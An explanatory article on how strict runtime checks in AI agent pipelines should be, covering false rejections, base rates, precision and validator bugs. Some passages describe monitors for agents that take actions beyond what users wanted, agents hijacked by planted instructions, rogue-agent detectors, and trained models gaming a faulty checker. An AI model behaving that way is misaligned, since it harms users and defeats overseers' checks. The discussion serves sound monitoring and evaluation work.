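# How strict runtime checks on AI agents should be: false alarms, retry loops and disabled assertions

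## Runtime checks in agent pipelines and the two ways they can be wrong

An agent pipeline is a program in which a language model takes several steps, calls tools such as databases and web services, and passes each output to the next step. Engineers usually put runtime checks between the steps. A runtime check is code, or another model, that examines an output while the system is running and returns pass or fail. If the output fails, the pipeline may log the failure, call the model again, refer the output to a person or stop, depending on its design.

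Developers do most of their testing of ordinary software before release. A language model's output can vary from call to call, and no prepared tests cover every document or request users will send, so some of the testing has to happen while the system is running. Runtime checks are part of the system around the model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 in-depth interviews, found that teams get reliability from the design of that surrounding system rather than from algorithmic advances.

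A runtime check can pass a wrong output, which defeats its purpose. It can also fail an acceptable output, which lets nothing bad through but wastes time and money. If this happens often enough, people may switch the check off.

### Wrong outputs that raise no error

Many failures in a pipeline are easy to detect, such as a tool timing out or returning an error code, and the surrounding program can react to them. An output that is wrong but well formed produces no such signal. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model-written database query that runs without errors but groups the records by the wrong key, so the user receives an incorrect table that looks normal.

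Tools can also fail this way. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) sent 219 altered requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. The services returned an accurate error for all 111 requests that broke a constraint stated in machine-checkable form. When the constraint was stated only in prose, 44 of 61 requests failed silently, meaning the service returned a success code and a readable body. Models working with these results detected the failure in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% of cases, they gave the user a false negative.

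An early error also tends to survive the later steps. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran the same task twice with the same model and, in one run, replaced one argument of the first tool call with a wrong value of the right type, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the final answer was wrong in 52.4% of the untouched runs and 74.5% of the altered ones. Among the 376 pairs in which the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The untouched runs failed so often partly because the prompt did not list the tools' parameters and some models often wrote an answer before any tool had run, so the increase is more informative than the starting level. In 157 of the 286 tasks that turned from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct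 argument.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures in a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page into a store of text. A model further along the pipeline read it and wrote an industry analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. Every unit test passed. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents that went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and people reading the output found roughly 70% of the failures. The incidents show how long a fluent false output can last when nothing examines its content, but they don't give a failure rate for agents in general, because they come from one system and Wu selected them for being silent.

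Software engineers' standard remedy is to fail fast. The program tests a condition where it should hold and, if it doesn't, raises an error there instead of carrying on with a bad value. The computer scientist Regehr writes that one benefit of assertions (checks that can fail only if the program has a bug) is that they shorten the distance between a bug and its visible effects. Suppose a model misreads the total on an invoice. Without a check, the mistake may surface weeks later as a supplier's complaint, several steps away from its cause. A check right after the reading step makes the failure visible immediately, while the document and the model's reply are still at hand. A person or program then has to handle the failure, which is worthwhile only if there really was a mistake.

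### Four kinds of check

A schema check compares the form of an output with a written description of its fields, types and permitted values. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, studied a three-step question-answering pipeline with a schema for each step. One rule required identifiers to have 3 to 31 characters, begin with a lower-case letter and contain only lower-case letters, digits and underscores. When a model was asked for the identifier of an entity whose name was a street address, it returned `888_7th_avenue`. The identifier matched the name, but the check rejected it because it began with a digit.

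A business rule tests whether the values make sense together. Peppol, a set of specifications for exchanging electronic invoices, requires the total with value-added tax to equal the total without it plus the tax. An invoice showing 1,000 net, 200 tax and a total of 1,250 breaks this rule even if every field is correctly formatted. Peppol validation checks syntax first, then compliance with the European invoicing standard, then Peppol's own general rules and finally country-specific rules.

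An executed test runs something and checks the result. A common example is running a repository's test suite after an agent has changed the code, but the method also works on data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tests the counts that a web service returns by sending it two more queries. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the number returned when the condition is left out. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 liver samples and the service ignores the filter for sex. It will count 120 liver samples from women and 120 from everyone else. Each count looks plausible alone, and the fault shows only when their sum, 240, is compared with the unfiltered count of 120.

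A model acting as judge reads an output and gives a verdict in words. In Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, the same model that did simulated customer-service work in a shop also reviewed the finished runs. As judge, it saw at most the last eight messages, cut to 300 characters each, and had no access to the shop's database.

Judges suit requirements that nobody can write as a formula, but their verdicts depend on the evidence they receive. Dip and colleagues tested one judge on the faulty counts, with seven models doing the task. Without the results of the extra queries, 70.8% of answers were wrong even when the program blocked whatever the judge rejected, compared with 74.0% with no guard. Giving the judge those results, with the same blocking, reduced the share to 6.1%.

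### The two-by-two table

Each verdict from a check falls into one of four cells. The counts below come from the shop experiment, where a hidden scoring program determined which of 229 runs were correct.

| | Check does not reject | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output acceptable (92) | correct acceptance: 76 | false rejection: 16 |
| Output wrong (137) | false acceptance: 54 | correct rejection: 83 |

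Each row yields one error rate:

- false rejection rate = false rejections ÷ all acceptable outputs = 16 ÷ 92, or 17%
- false acceptance rate = false acceptances ÷ all wrong outputs = 54 ÷ 137, or 39%

The agent had not claimed to be finished in six of the 54 runs, so 48 wrong results went out as complete. That is 21% of all runs, compared with the 57% that would have gone out without the judge. The judge cost less than one cent per run. On a smaller set of airline tasks, Zhang and colleagues found the same false acceptance rate (the judge did not reject 16 of 41 wrong runs), but the judge also rejected 7 of 17 correct runs, or 41%. The samples are small, but they suggest that a check's error rates on one kind of work may not apply to another.

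The two rates need separate measurement because a single accuracy figure can't distinguish a check that rejects good work from one that accepts nearly everything. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write executable checks for 222 agent tasks and ran the checks on solutions whose correctness was known. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found the reverse when models judged feedback on faulty programs. The judges accepted at least 96% of correct outputs but rejected at most 25% of wrong ones.

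An engineer can't calculate a check's precision, the share of its rejections that are justified, from these two rates alone. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often the agent's outputs are wrong.

Filling in the table requires a source of truth independent of the check, and human labels do not always supply one. Three annotators in Gurram's study agreed closely, though they had seen descriptions of the tasks but not the right answers. In 18 cases, their majority verdict conflicted with that of a program that recomputed the answers. The recomputed data supported the program in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous.

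### Strictness and severity

Engineers who call a check too strict may mean that it accepts too narrow a set of outputs, or that the response to a failed check is too drastic. The first is a problem of strictness and the second a problem of severity, which ranges from a log entry to a halt. The two problems have different remedies.

A Peppol rule on discounts and surcharges shows how a check's strictness can be set. If an invoice gives a base amount and a percentage, the stated discount or surcharge must match their product to within 0.02. A discount of 33% on 99.99 comes to 32.9967, but another rule limits such amounts to two decimals, so a supplier can write 33.00 instead. A check for exact equality would reject this correct invoice every time, while the tolerance lets it through.

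A rule's severity is chosen separately from its strictness. Peppol labels each rule either "fatal", meaning that a failure makes the invoice invalid, or "warning", meaning that it does not. For invoices between two German parties, one "warning" rule requires the seller's email address to have exactly one @ sign, at least two characters on each side of it, and no dot at the beginning or end. An address such as `j@firma.de` fails, although mail may well reach it, but a program can log the failure and still process the invoice. Another rule is much looser, since it requires only that the seller's contact point be present and nearly any text will satisfy it, yet it is labeled "fatal".

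How severely a check responds can matter more than how well it detects faults. In experiments by Dip and colleagues, agents that received a warning from the count check still gave wrong answers in 70.1% of faulty runs, barely fewer than with no guard. When the program withheld the suspect value, the figure fell to 1.7%, mostly because agents reported that the count could not be determined, not because they gave the correct answer.

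### A running example

A hypothetical agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month in five model steps: it reads the document, identifies the supplier, finds the matching order, assigns the cost to an account and drafts the payment. One check examines the output of each step. At every step, 1% of outputs are wrong. The check catches 90% of these and rejects 5% of the correct ones, so its false acceptance rate is 10% and its false rejection rate is 5%. Before any retry, a month's 50,000 outputs divide as follows.

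| | Check passes | Check fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output correct | 47,025 | 2,475 | 49,500 |
| Output wrong | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The figures are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, but the task is realistic. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports a tool that read 94% of invoice fields correctly, and 91% in the more varied line items, so an error rate of 1% per step is on the optimistic side. The assumed check is optimistic too, since none of the judges and model-written checks described above combines a 90% catch rate with only 5% false rejections. Exact arithmetic rules can do better, but only on the faults they cover.

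Designers of such systems have a reason to prefer strict checks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must flag supplier invoices for human review, and it identifies a missed fault as the costly error. The share of faulty invoices flagged makes up 30% of the score, and the general accuracy of the flags makes up another 30%. A missed fault lowers both measures and a false flag lowers only accuracy, so an agent tuned to that score loses more by missing a fault than by stopping a good invoice.

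The pipeline retries each of the 2,475 correct outputs that fail a check, unless it stops or passes the output to a person. Retries add model calls and waiting time. Verma's pipeline would have needed only three attempts per question if every output had passed, but the average on one question set ranged from 3.04 to 7.96 depending on the model. Many of those rejections, however, were for real formatting faults. Staff who investigate the failures and keep finding correct invoices have reason to distrust the check, and the bill and the delays give their managers a reason to want it removed. In the mild outcome, which Regehr describes for assertions that are too strict, the check fails spuriously and somebody has to relax it. If somebody switches it off instead, the pipeline runs faster and more cheaply, but the number of wrong outputs that pass unnoticed to the next step rises from 50 a month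 to 500.

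## Checks that reject correct outputs

In the invoice example, the checks reject 2,475 correct outputs a month. A check rejects correct outputs when it is stricter than the task requires. Its author may have guessed a limit, combined two constraints into one rule, or never told the model about a rule. Some tests accept only the solution their author had in mind. The program that applies the rules (the validator) can also have bugs.

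Much of the detailed evidence comes from Verma's three-step question-answering pipeline. The first step identifies the entities in a question, the second gathers facts about them and the third writes an answer. Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on questions from two public collections, HotpotQA and FinanceBench, and analyzed 3,997 attempts. The prompt for each step contained a schema for the reply, and Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, checked the reply against it. If the check failed, the program called the model again with the error message added, up to three more times. The models failed 1,126 attempts (28.2%), but one small model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, accounted for 878 of these. Without it, the failure rate was 9.3%.

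### Limits set by guesswork

Verma's schema allowed 250 characters for notes on how well the facts covered the question, and 400 for each fact and for the final answer. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed 28 of 178 attempts under these limits. In 18 of the 28, a text was too long. Eight notes had 251 to 315 characters, nine answers had 417 to 500, and one fact had 480.

Verma then validated the same 178 stored outputs against looser limits of 1,000 characters for notes, 1,200 for answers and 800 for facts. Failures fell from 28 to 10 because all 18 texts that had been too long now passed. The ten that still failed had other faults.

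Whether the 18 were false rejections depends on what the limits were for. The prompt stated the limits, so the model had broken an instruction, and a later step may need them. For example, if a program stores the notes in a database column that holds 250 characters, a 251-character note won't fit. Verma acknowledges this and concludes only that the application has a mismatch to resolve. In Verma's own pipeline, the published code passes the facts but not the notes to the next step, so the next model never depended on the notes' length. Verma advises measuring how long a model's outputs are before setting a limit. The study did not check whether the answers were right, so it can't show how many correct answers the limits rejected.

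A limit derived from data can also be wrong. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. Among other faults, the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With corrected grading and a less restrictive scaffold (the program that runs the model as an agent), the model scored 95%.

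Most of that jump came from the new scaffold, which raised the score from 42% to 78%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Grading corrections then raised it to 95%. The benchmark's maintainers had run every task three times by hand and used the spread of the results to calculate a range of acceptable answers. Where the three runs agreed exactly, there was no spread, so a tiny numerical difference was enough to fail an answer. The maintainers regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one that depended on a dataset no longer online.

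These faults were hard to see when the maintainers built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored only about 20%. Better agents later reached the right result by methods the maintainers had not expected, and the grader failed some of these correct solutions. A runtime check that seemed harmless could likewise start rejecting correct outputs after a team upgrades the model in its pipeline.

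### Error messages that name the wrong fault

The rejected identifier `888_7th_avenue` would have passed as `building_888_7th_avenue`, but nothing in the task told the model which of many possible changes to make.

The pattern that forbids leading digits, `^[a-z][a-z0-9_]{2,30}$`, also limits length. The brackets list the permitted characters, and `{2,30}` sets how many may follow the first letter. An identifier that is too long therefore produces the same error type as one with a forbidden character. The natural response to a pattern error is to permit more kinds of characters, which doesn't fix identifiers that are too long. When Verma permitted leading digits, capital letters and hyphens, two GPT-5.6 models went from four identifiers with a forbidden leading digit to none, but from four over-long identifiers to ten. These counts are small and come from separate runs, so the increase may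 be chance. Verma recommends making the length limit a separate rule so that the error log shows which constraint failed.

Formatting can hide other faults in a reply. Models often put structured data inside a Markdown code fence, a pair of lines of three backticks that make a chat program display the text between them as code. Verma's validator could parse only bare JSON, a text format for structured data, so it rejected fenced replies. Fences accounted for 681 of the 1,126 failures. When Verma removed them and validated the contents, 48.0% passed. The other 354 replies broke a second rule, nearly always a length limit, which the validator had not reported because it could not parse them.

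Claude Haiku 4.5 put a code fence around all 475 of its first attempts, although the prompt forbade it, and every one failed. On the second attempt, after the parse error, 240 replies passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt on, no reply had a fence, and every failure was a text over its length limit. In 24 runs, one step used up all four attempts and the run ended without an answer. In all 24, the same field was too long on every attempt, but in 23 of them no error message mentioned length until after the third attempt, when one attempt remained.

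Haiku completed 142 of its 166 runs. It averaged 9.36 attempts per completed run, including attempts on runs that never finished, against a minimum of three. Stripping the fences before validation would have avoided some of the retries, but in the fact-gathering step only 21 of the 166 first replies would have been valid with the fence removed. Verma also suggests building the error message from the stripped text, so that it reports the length violation immediately. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce retries.

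The hidden faults can mislead an engineer who is trying to improve the prompt. In a small comparison, Verma added examples of correct and incorrect formatting to Haiku's instructions. Fences appeared in 25.0% of attempts with the new prompt and 49.0% with the original. The share of over-long replies, including those hidden inside fences, was about the same, at 36.9% with the new prompt and 37.8% with the original. But the log showed only the visible length failures, which were 22.7% with the new prompt and 14.4% with the original, so an engineer relying on it could conclude that the new prompt had made the model wordier.

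### Rules the model never saw

Verma's schema required the identifiers listed in support of the final answer to follow the same pattern as the others, but the prompt never stated this rule, so the model could learn it only by failing. Four attempts broke the rule, and three of them came from the only run that GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, did not complete. That run ran out of retries even though each error message named the required pattern. The prompt stated four other rules, which required fields to agree with one another, and none of the 2,875 attempts that reached those rules broke them. Four failures are too few to estimate how much damage unstated rules do in general.

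Benchmark designers have made the same mistake. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, an agent can write a working script and fail. The evaluation organization METR found that some of its tasks told agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. As a rule of thumb, when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic considers a broken task more likely than an incapable model.

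### Tests tied to one solution

Software tests often require details that the task doesn't specify. The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues from open-source Python projects. A model changes the code to resolve an issue, and the change is then checked with tests the model has not seen. The benchmark is not a runtime check, but a pipeline that runs a repository's tests on an agent's changes uses the same kind of test. Outsiders can also audit the benchmark because it is public.

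SWE-bench uses tests that each project's developers wrote to confirm that their own fix worked, so a correct fix with a different design may fail. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* named overly specific tests as a weakness of the original benchmark. To build the Verified version, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and filtered out those with serious faults.

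The review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

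One problem asked for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints. The tests imported `get_annotation`, a function the original developers wrote for their own solution, but the description never mentioned it. Any solution without a function of that name failed with an import error before the tests checked its behavior. Another problem came from a change that fixed three faults in the mathematical function `nthroot_mod`. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed on the others.

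OpenAI chose the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Faulty tests are likely to be more common among problems that models fail, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 if the other 362 are all sound.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how many of the 500 problems have tests that reject correct fixes. They had two language models read each problem's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 23% of the problems. On problems whose status was already known, the pair had flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. One flagged problem was to stop a date-entry form from crashing when a user submits an enormous number. The tests required the form's code to return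 exactly the text "0-0-0", although the description did not say what to return. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the code already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

To check whether such tests had rejected working code, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen them and then regraded 2,186 failed patches (proposed code changes). With the looser tests, 61% passed, though some of those patches may still be wrong because looser tests also accept more incorrect code. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejections on flagged problems were unjustified, but it doesn't show exactly how many.

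OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too, with overly strict tests among the main causes, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

Rules that compare short answers can also reject correct ones because of notation. Developers who train models on mathematics use such rules to decide automatically which answers to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers rejected an average of 7% to 14% of correct mathematical answers, depending on the checker, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), two language models re-examined 226,000 mathematical answers that one such checker had rejected, and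 both judged 38.5% of them correct. That figure is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with the survey's figures, which are shares of correct answers. Most of the errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers on known answers that had been rewritten without changing their meaning, and the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For one checker, spaces and punctuation such as a final period caused 93.0% of the failures. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the rates on real outputs will differ.

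### Bugs in the validator

A check can apply a correct rule incorrectly. Digibee runs a platform on which businesses connect their systems, using integrations written in its own JSON-based language. The company uses language models to write these integrations from descriptions of what customers need. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) compares the tool that did this in production with a new one. Both tools submit each integration to the platform's validator and test it in the real engine with simulated outside services.

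The validator rejected correct programs in four ways:

- It did not recognize references to variables defined for the whole platform.
- It mistook the name of a data field for a call to a function.
- It tried out expressions with empty values in place of data, and the conversion of the empty value failed.
- Its grammar did not allow a valid way of referring to the current item in a loop.

A tool that acts on every error message will try to repair correct code. The old tool kept rewriting the program until the validator reported no problems or the tool reached a stopping point. During development, Chaves and colleagues found that acting on every message damaged correct steps, though they give no figures. The new tool therefore sorts the messages and acts only on those that point to real errors.

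The researchers counted a program as a pass if it was valid and the engine ran it without an exception. The table gives the pass rates on 21 customer cases, first with every validator message counted as an error and then with the false ones ignored for both tools.

| | October, every message counted | October, false messages discounted | November, false messages discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | 81.0% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
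| Old tool | 73.8% | 78.6% | 96.8% |

Excluding the false messages helped the new tool more in October because it had left them in place, while the old tool had tried to get rid of them. Across this set and a second one, the new tool led by 11.9 percentage points with the false messages excluded, but by 4.3 points with every message counted, a difference that could be due to chance.

By November, the old tool's pass rate had risen to match the new one's, and its cost per case on these 21 cases was 1.8 times what it had been. Its developers had allowed it more rounds of correction, which probably explains part of both changes. But the test environment had also changed, and Chaves and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

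On 32 further cases, which neither tool's developers had used, a bug in the validator caused most of the gap between the tools. The validator rejected 12 programs that referred to platform-wide variables, 11 from the new tool and one from the old, although all 12 ran in the engine. Discounting those rejections cut the old tool's lead from 9.4 points to 1.6, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

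The researchers had a stake in what counted as a false message. They had worked on both tools, their team maintains the validator, and no independent reviewer checked the four categories. They added two of the categories after looking at the old tool's remaining errors. The engine provides a partial safeguard, since it ran 21 of the 22 programs that the sorting cleared in November. But a successful run shows only that a program works along one normal path with simulated services, not that it does what the customer wanted.

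An expensive loop can have causes other than an overly strict check. An earlier version of the old tool had a faulty stop condition, so after a program had passed its test, the tool kept validating and testing until it had used up its token budget, a cap on the amount of text the model may process. Fixing the fault roughly halved cost and time and left the pass rate unchanged. Someone looking only at the bill might have loosened the validator, but that would not have stopped the loop.

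### Whether loosening a check lets errors in

Every remedy for a narrow rule makes the check accept more outputs, and some of those may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified already accepted some wrong patches, even though other tests in it were too strict. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for the benchmark, which rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.78%) that had passed the original tests. Relaxing every test in response to OpenAI's audit would have let more wrong patches through.

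Accepting wrong answers can also do more harm than rejecting right ones, at least in training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. A checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format slowed learning, but the models eventually did about as well as with a correct checker. A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" ruined the training, because the models learned to write code-like text with arbitrary numbers. The experiment is a weaker argument for strict runtime checks than for strict checks in training, because these models were learning from the checker's verdicts, while a model in a pipeline usually stays the same from one call to the next.

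Stricter checks can also reject correct outputs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of the stronger SWE-bench tests found they had tied new tests to the original solution in 53 of the 500 problems, and that they revised or removed those tests before the final evaluation. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well tests written by coding agents tell good patches from bad. The tests that caught the most wrong patches rejected 88.57% of them but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

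Reducing false rejections increases false acceptances when a check is a simple threshold, but many checks make the two errors for unrelated reasons. One checker that Xin tested could not process 12.7% of the correct answers it received. It also accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, because it allowed an error of one part in ten thousand. A smaller tolerance would remove those false acceptances without affecting the answers it could not process.

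Digibee's validator was also too strict in some places and too lenient in others. It rejected valid variable references but accepted programs in which a numeric error code was written as a decimal, and the engine then failed when it reached that step. Adding support for platform-wide variables would make the validator less strict but more accurate, because it would accept more correct programs and no more bad error codes. Chaves and colleagues conclude that programs should be judged by running them in the engine rather than by the validator's result.

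## Why most rejections can be false when errors are rare

A check that rejects only a small share of correct outputs can still be wrong about most of what it rejects. At each step of the invoice pipeline, the check catches 90 of the month's 100 wrong outputs, but it rejects 5% of the 9,900 correct ones, or 495. Only 90 of its 585 rejections are justified, so its precision is 15%.

Most rejections can be false even when the validator has no bugs and its limits are well chosen. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so rejecting 5% of the correct ones produces many more rejections than rejecting 90% of the wrong ones.

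### Precision and the base rate

The general calculation needs the base rate b, the false rejection rate f and the detection rate d, which is the share of wrong outputs that the check rejects. Justified rejections make up bd of all outputs and false rejections make up (1 − b)f, so

precision = bd ÷ (bd + (1 − b)f)

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the theorem that converts the probability of a rejection given an error into the probability of an error given a rejection. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) also gives the rule in terms of odds:

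odds of an error after a rejection = (d ÷ f) × (b ÷ (1 − b))

Before the check, the odds that an invoice output is wrong are 1 to 99. The check is 18 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one (90% ÷ 5%), so after a rejection the odds are 18 to 99, a precision of 15%. Cutting the false rejection rate to 0.5% makes the ratio 180 and raises precision to 65%. Detecting every wrong output while still rejecting 5% of correct ones would raise precision only to 17%.

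The table gives the precision of a check that catches 90% of errors.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Precision if f = 5% | Precision if f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 15% |

If a team installs a better model and keeps the same check, a larger share of the rejections will be false. Suppose the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The check still rejects about 500 correct outputs a month, but the model now makes only 10 errors a month, and the check catches 9 of them. One error a month gets through instead of ten. However, only about one rejection in 57 is a real error, compared with one in six or seven before.

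### What measured rates imply

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a check on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a model reviews actions that could do damage, such as shell commands, and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorized. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

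Precision, the share of blocks that are justified, depends on how often the agent attempts dangerous actions. If one action in 100 is dangerous, 68% of blocks are justified. At one in 1,000 the figure is 17%, and at one in 10,000 it is 2%. The detection rate is uncertain because it comes from a sample of 52, but even perfect detection would raise the one-in-1,000 figure only to 20%.

*PGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail, a check that screens what users send to a model and what the model replies. Its variants blocked an average of 2.32% to 2.80% of replies in harmless text from real traffic. Even if the guardrail caught every harmful reply, at most 30% of its blocks would be justified if one reply in 100 were harmful, and at most 4% if one in 1,000 were.

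Checks usually look much better on prepared test data, because it contains far more wrong cases than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for agents that misbehave or follow an attacker's planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. A detector they trained flagged 77.1% of hijacked runs and 19.2% of the others. On their test data, where half the runs were hijacked, those rates give a precision of about 80%. If 2% of runs are hijacked, precision is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

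The false rejection rate also depends on which correct cases the check is run on. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless runs are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the tools' names, so that every tool looked new to the detector, the share of harmless runs it flagged rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. An engineer who takes f from a published test may therefore get a very inaccurate estimate of precision, even with the right base rate.

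A favorable precision figure may also not hold where errors are rarer than in the test set. In *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, a model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the rest. Rogue runs were 8.1% of the test set, so 60% of its alerts were correct. If only 1% of runs were rogue and these rates held, 15% of its alerts would be correct.

### False rejections over a whole run

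An invoice goes through five checks, each of which wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs. If the checks err independently, a fully correct run has a 23% chance of at least one false rejection (1 − 0.95^5). Adding checks can offset much of the gain from making each one more accurate. With twenty checks that each reject 1% of correct outputs, 18% of correct runs still get a false rejection. Keeping that share at 5% would require a false rejection rate of about 1% per check with five checks, or about 0.26% with twenty.

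Checks are rarely independent, since a blurred scan or an unusual supplier name may trip several of them. If all five checks wrongly rejected the same invoices, only 5% of correct runs would be affected, but each of those would get five rejections. If no two checks wrongly rejected the same invoice, 25% of correct runs would be affected. The average is a quarter of a false rejection per correct run in every case. Correlation changes how many runs share the rejections, which matters a great deal if one rejection stops a run and much less if each rejection only adds one more model call.

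Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this clustering. One agent repeatedly asks another for a secret that the second agent has been told to keep. Before each of the second agent's model calls, a detector reads its internal activations and predicts whether the call will reveal the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of calls in runs where nobody asked for the secret. Runs in which the second agent was asked but never gave in had a median of 23 calls. If flags at that rate were independent, 69% of these runs would have had at least one, but only 59% did. Even with this clustering, halting the second agent at the first flag would have stopped most of the runs in which it behaved well.

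When Raghav raised the threshold until only about one in twenty of those runs was flagged, the detector caught 21% of the leaking calls, down from 82%. A tolerable false alarm rate per call can therefore require a very different threshold from a tolerable rate per run. *E-valuator* (2025) sets the threshold for whole runs directly, deriving it from the highest score that each run in a calibration set reaches at any step. The chosen false alarm rate then applies to the whole run, regardless of its length.

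Per-session figures are also hard to interpret because false alarms accumulate over a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and cites this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But if the check blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of a block even when every action is harmless. The blocks at Gusto could therefore be mostly justified or mostly false.

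### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In 2000, Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can achieve. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy alone, ignoring how common the condition is.

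Axelsson considers a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which might write 1,000,000 audit records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day and each leaves traces in about ten records, the base rate of intrusion records is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

The argument also assumes that the site has one security officer, who has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms, especially if about half are false. Axelsson considered even this generous, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. How people react to such alarms is a separate question, but the argument depends on some limit to what the officer will tolerate.

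Bayes' rule then gives the share of alarms that are real. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. With a more plausible detection rate of 70%, the share falls to 58%. If false alarms rise to 1 harmless event in 1,000, at most 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson grouped the records into events of ten, so this rate produces about 100 false alarms a day, compared with two intrusions.

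Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the required level, though it was unclear whether they would do so outside the tests. Axelsson concluded that engineers should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect, not the number of harmless events.

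The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on estimates that Axelsson called subjective. Nobody had measured how many false alarms security officers would tolerate, and the choice of ten records as one event was partly a convenience. An agent pipeline may have a much higher base rate. The invoice example's rate of 1% is 500 times Axelsson's, so a false rejection rate of 0.5% is low enough for most rejections to be justified. Destructive commands from a coding agent are probably much rarer than misread invoices, so a check on them is closer to Axelsson's case.

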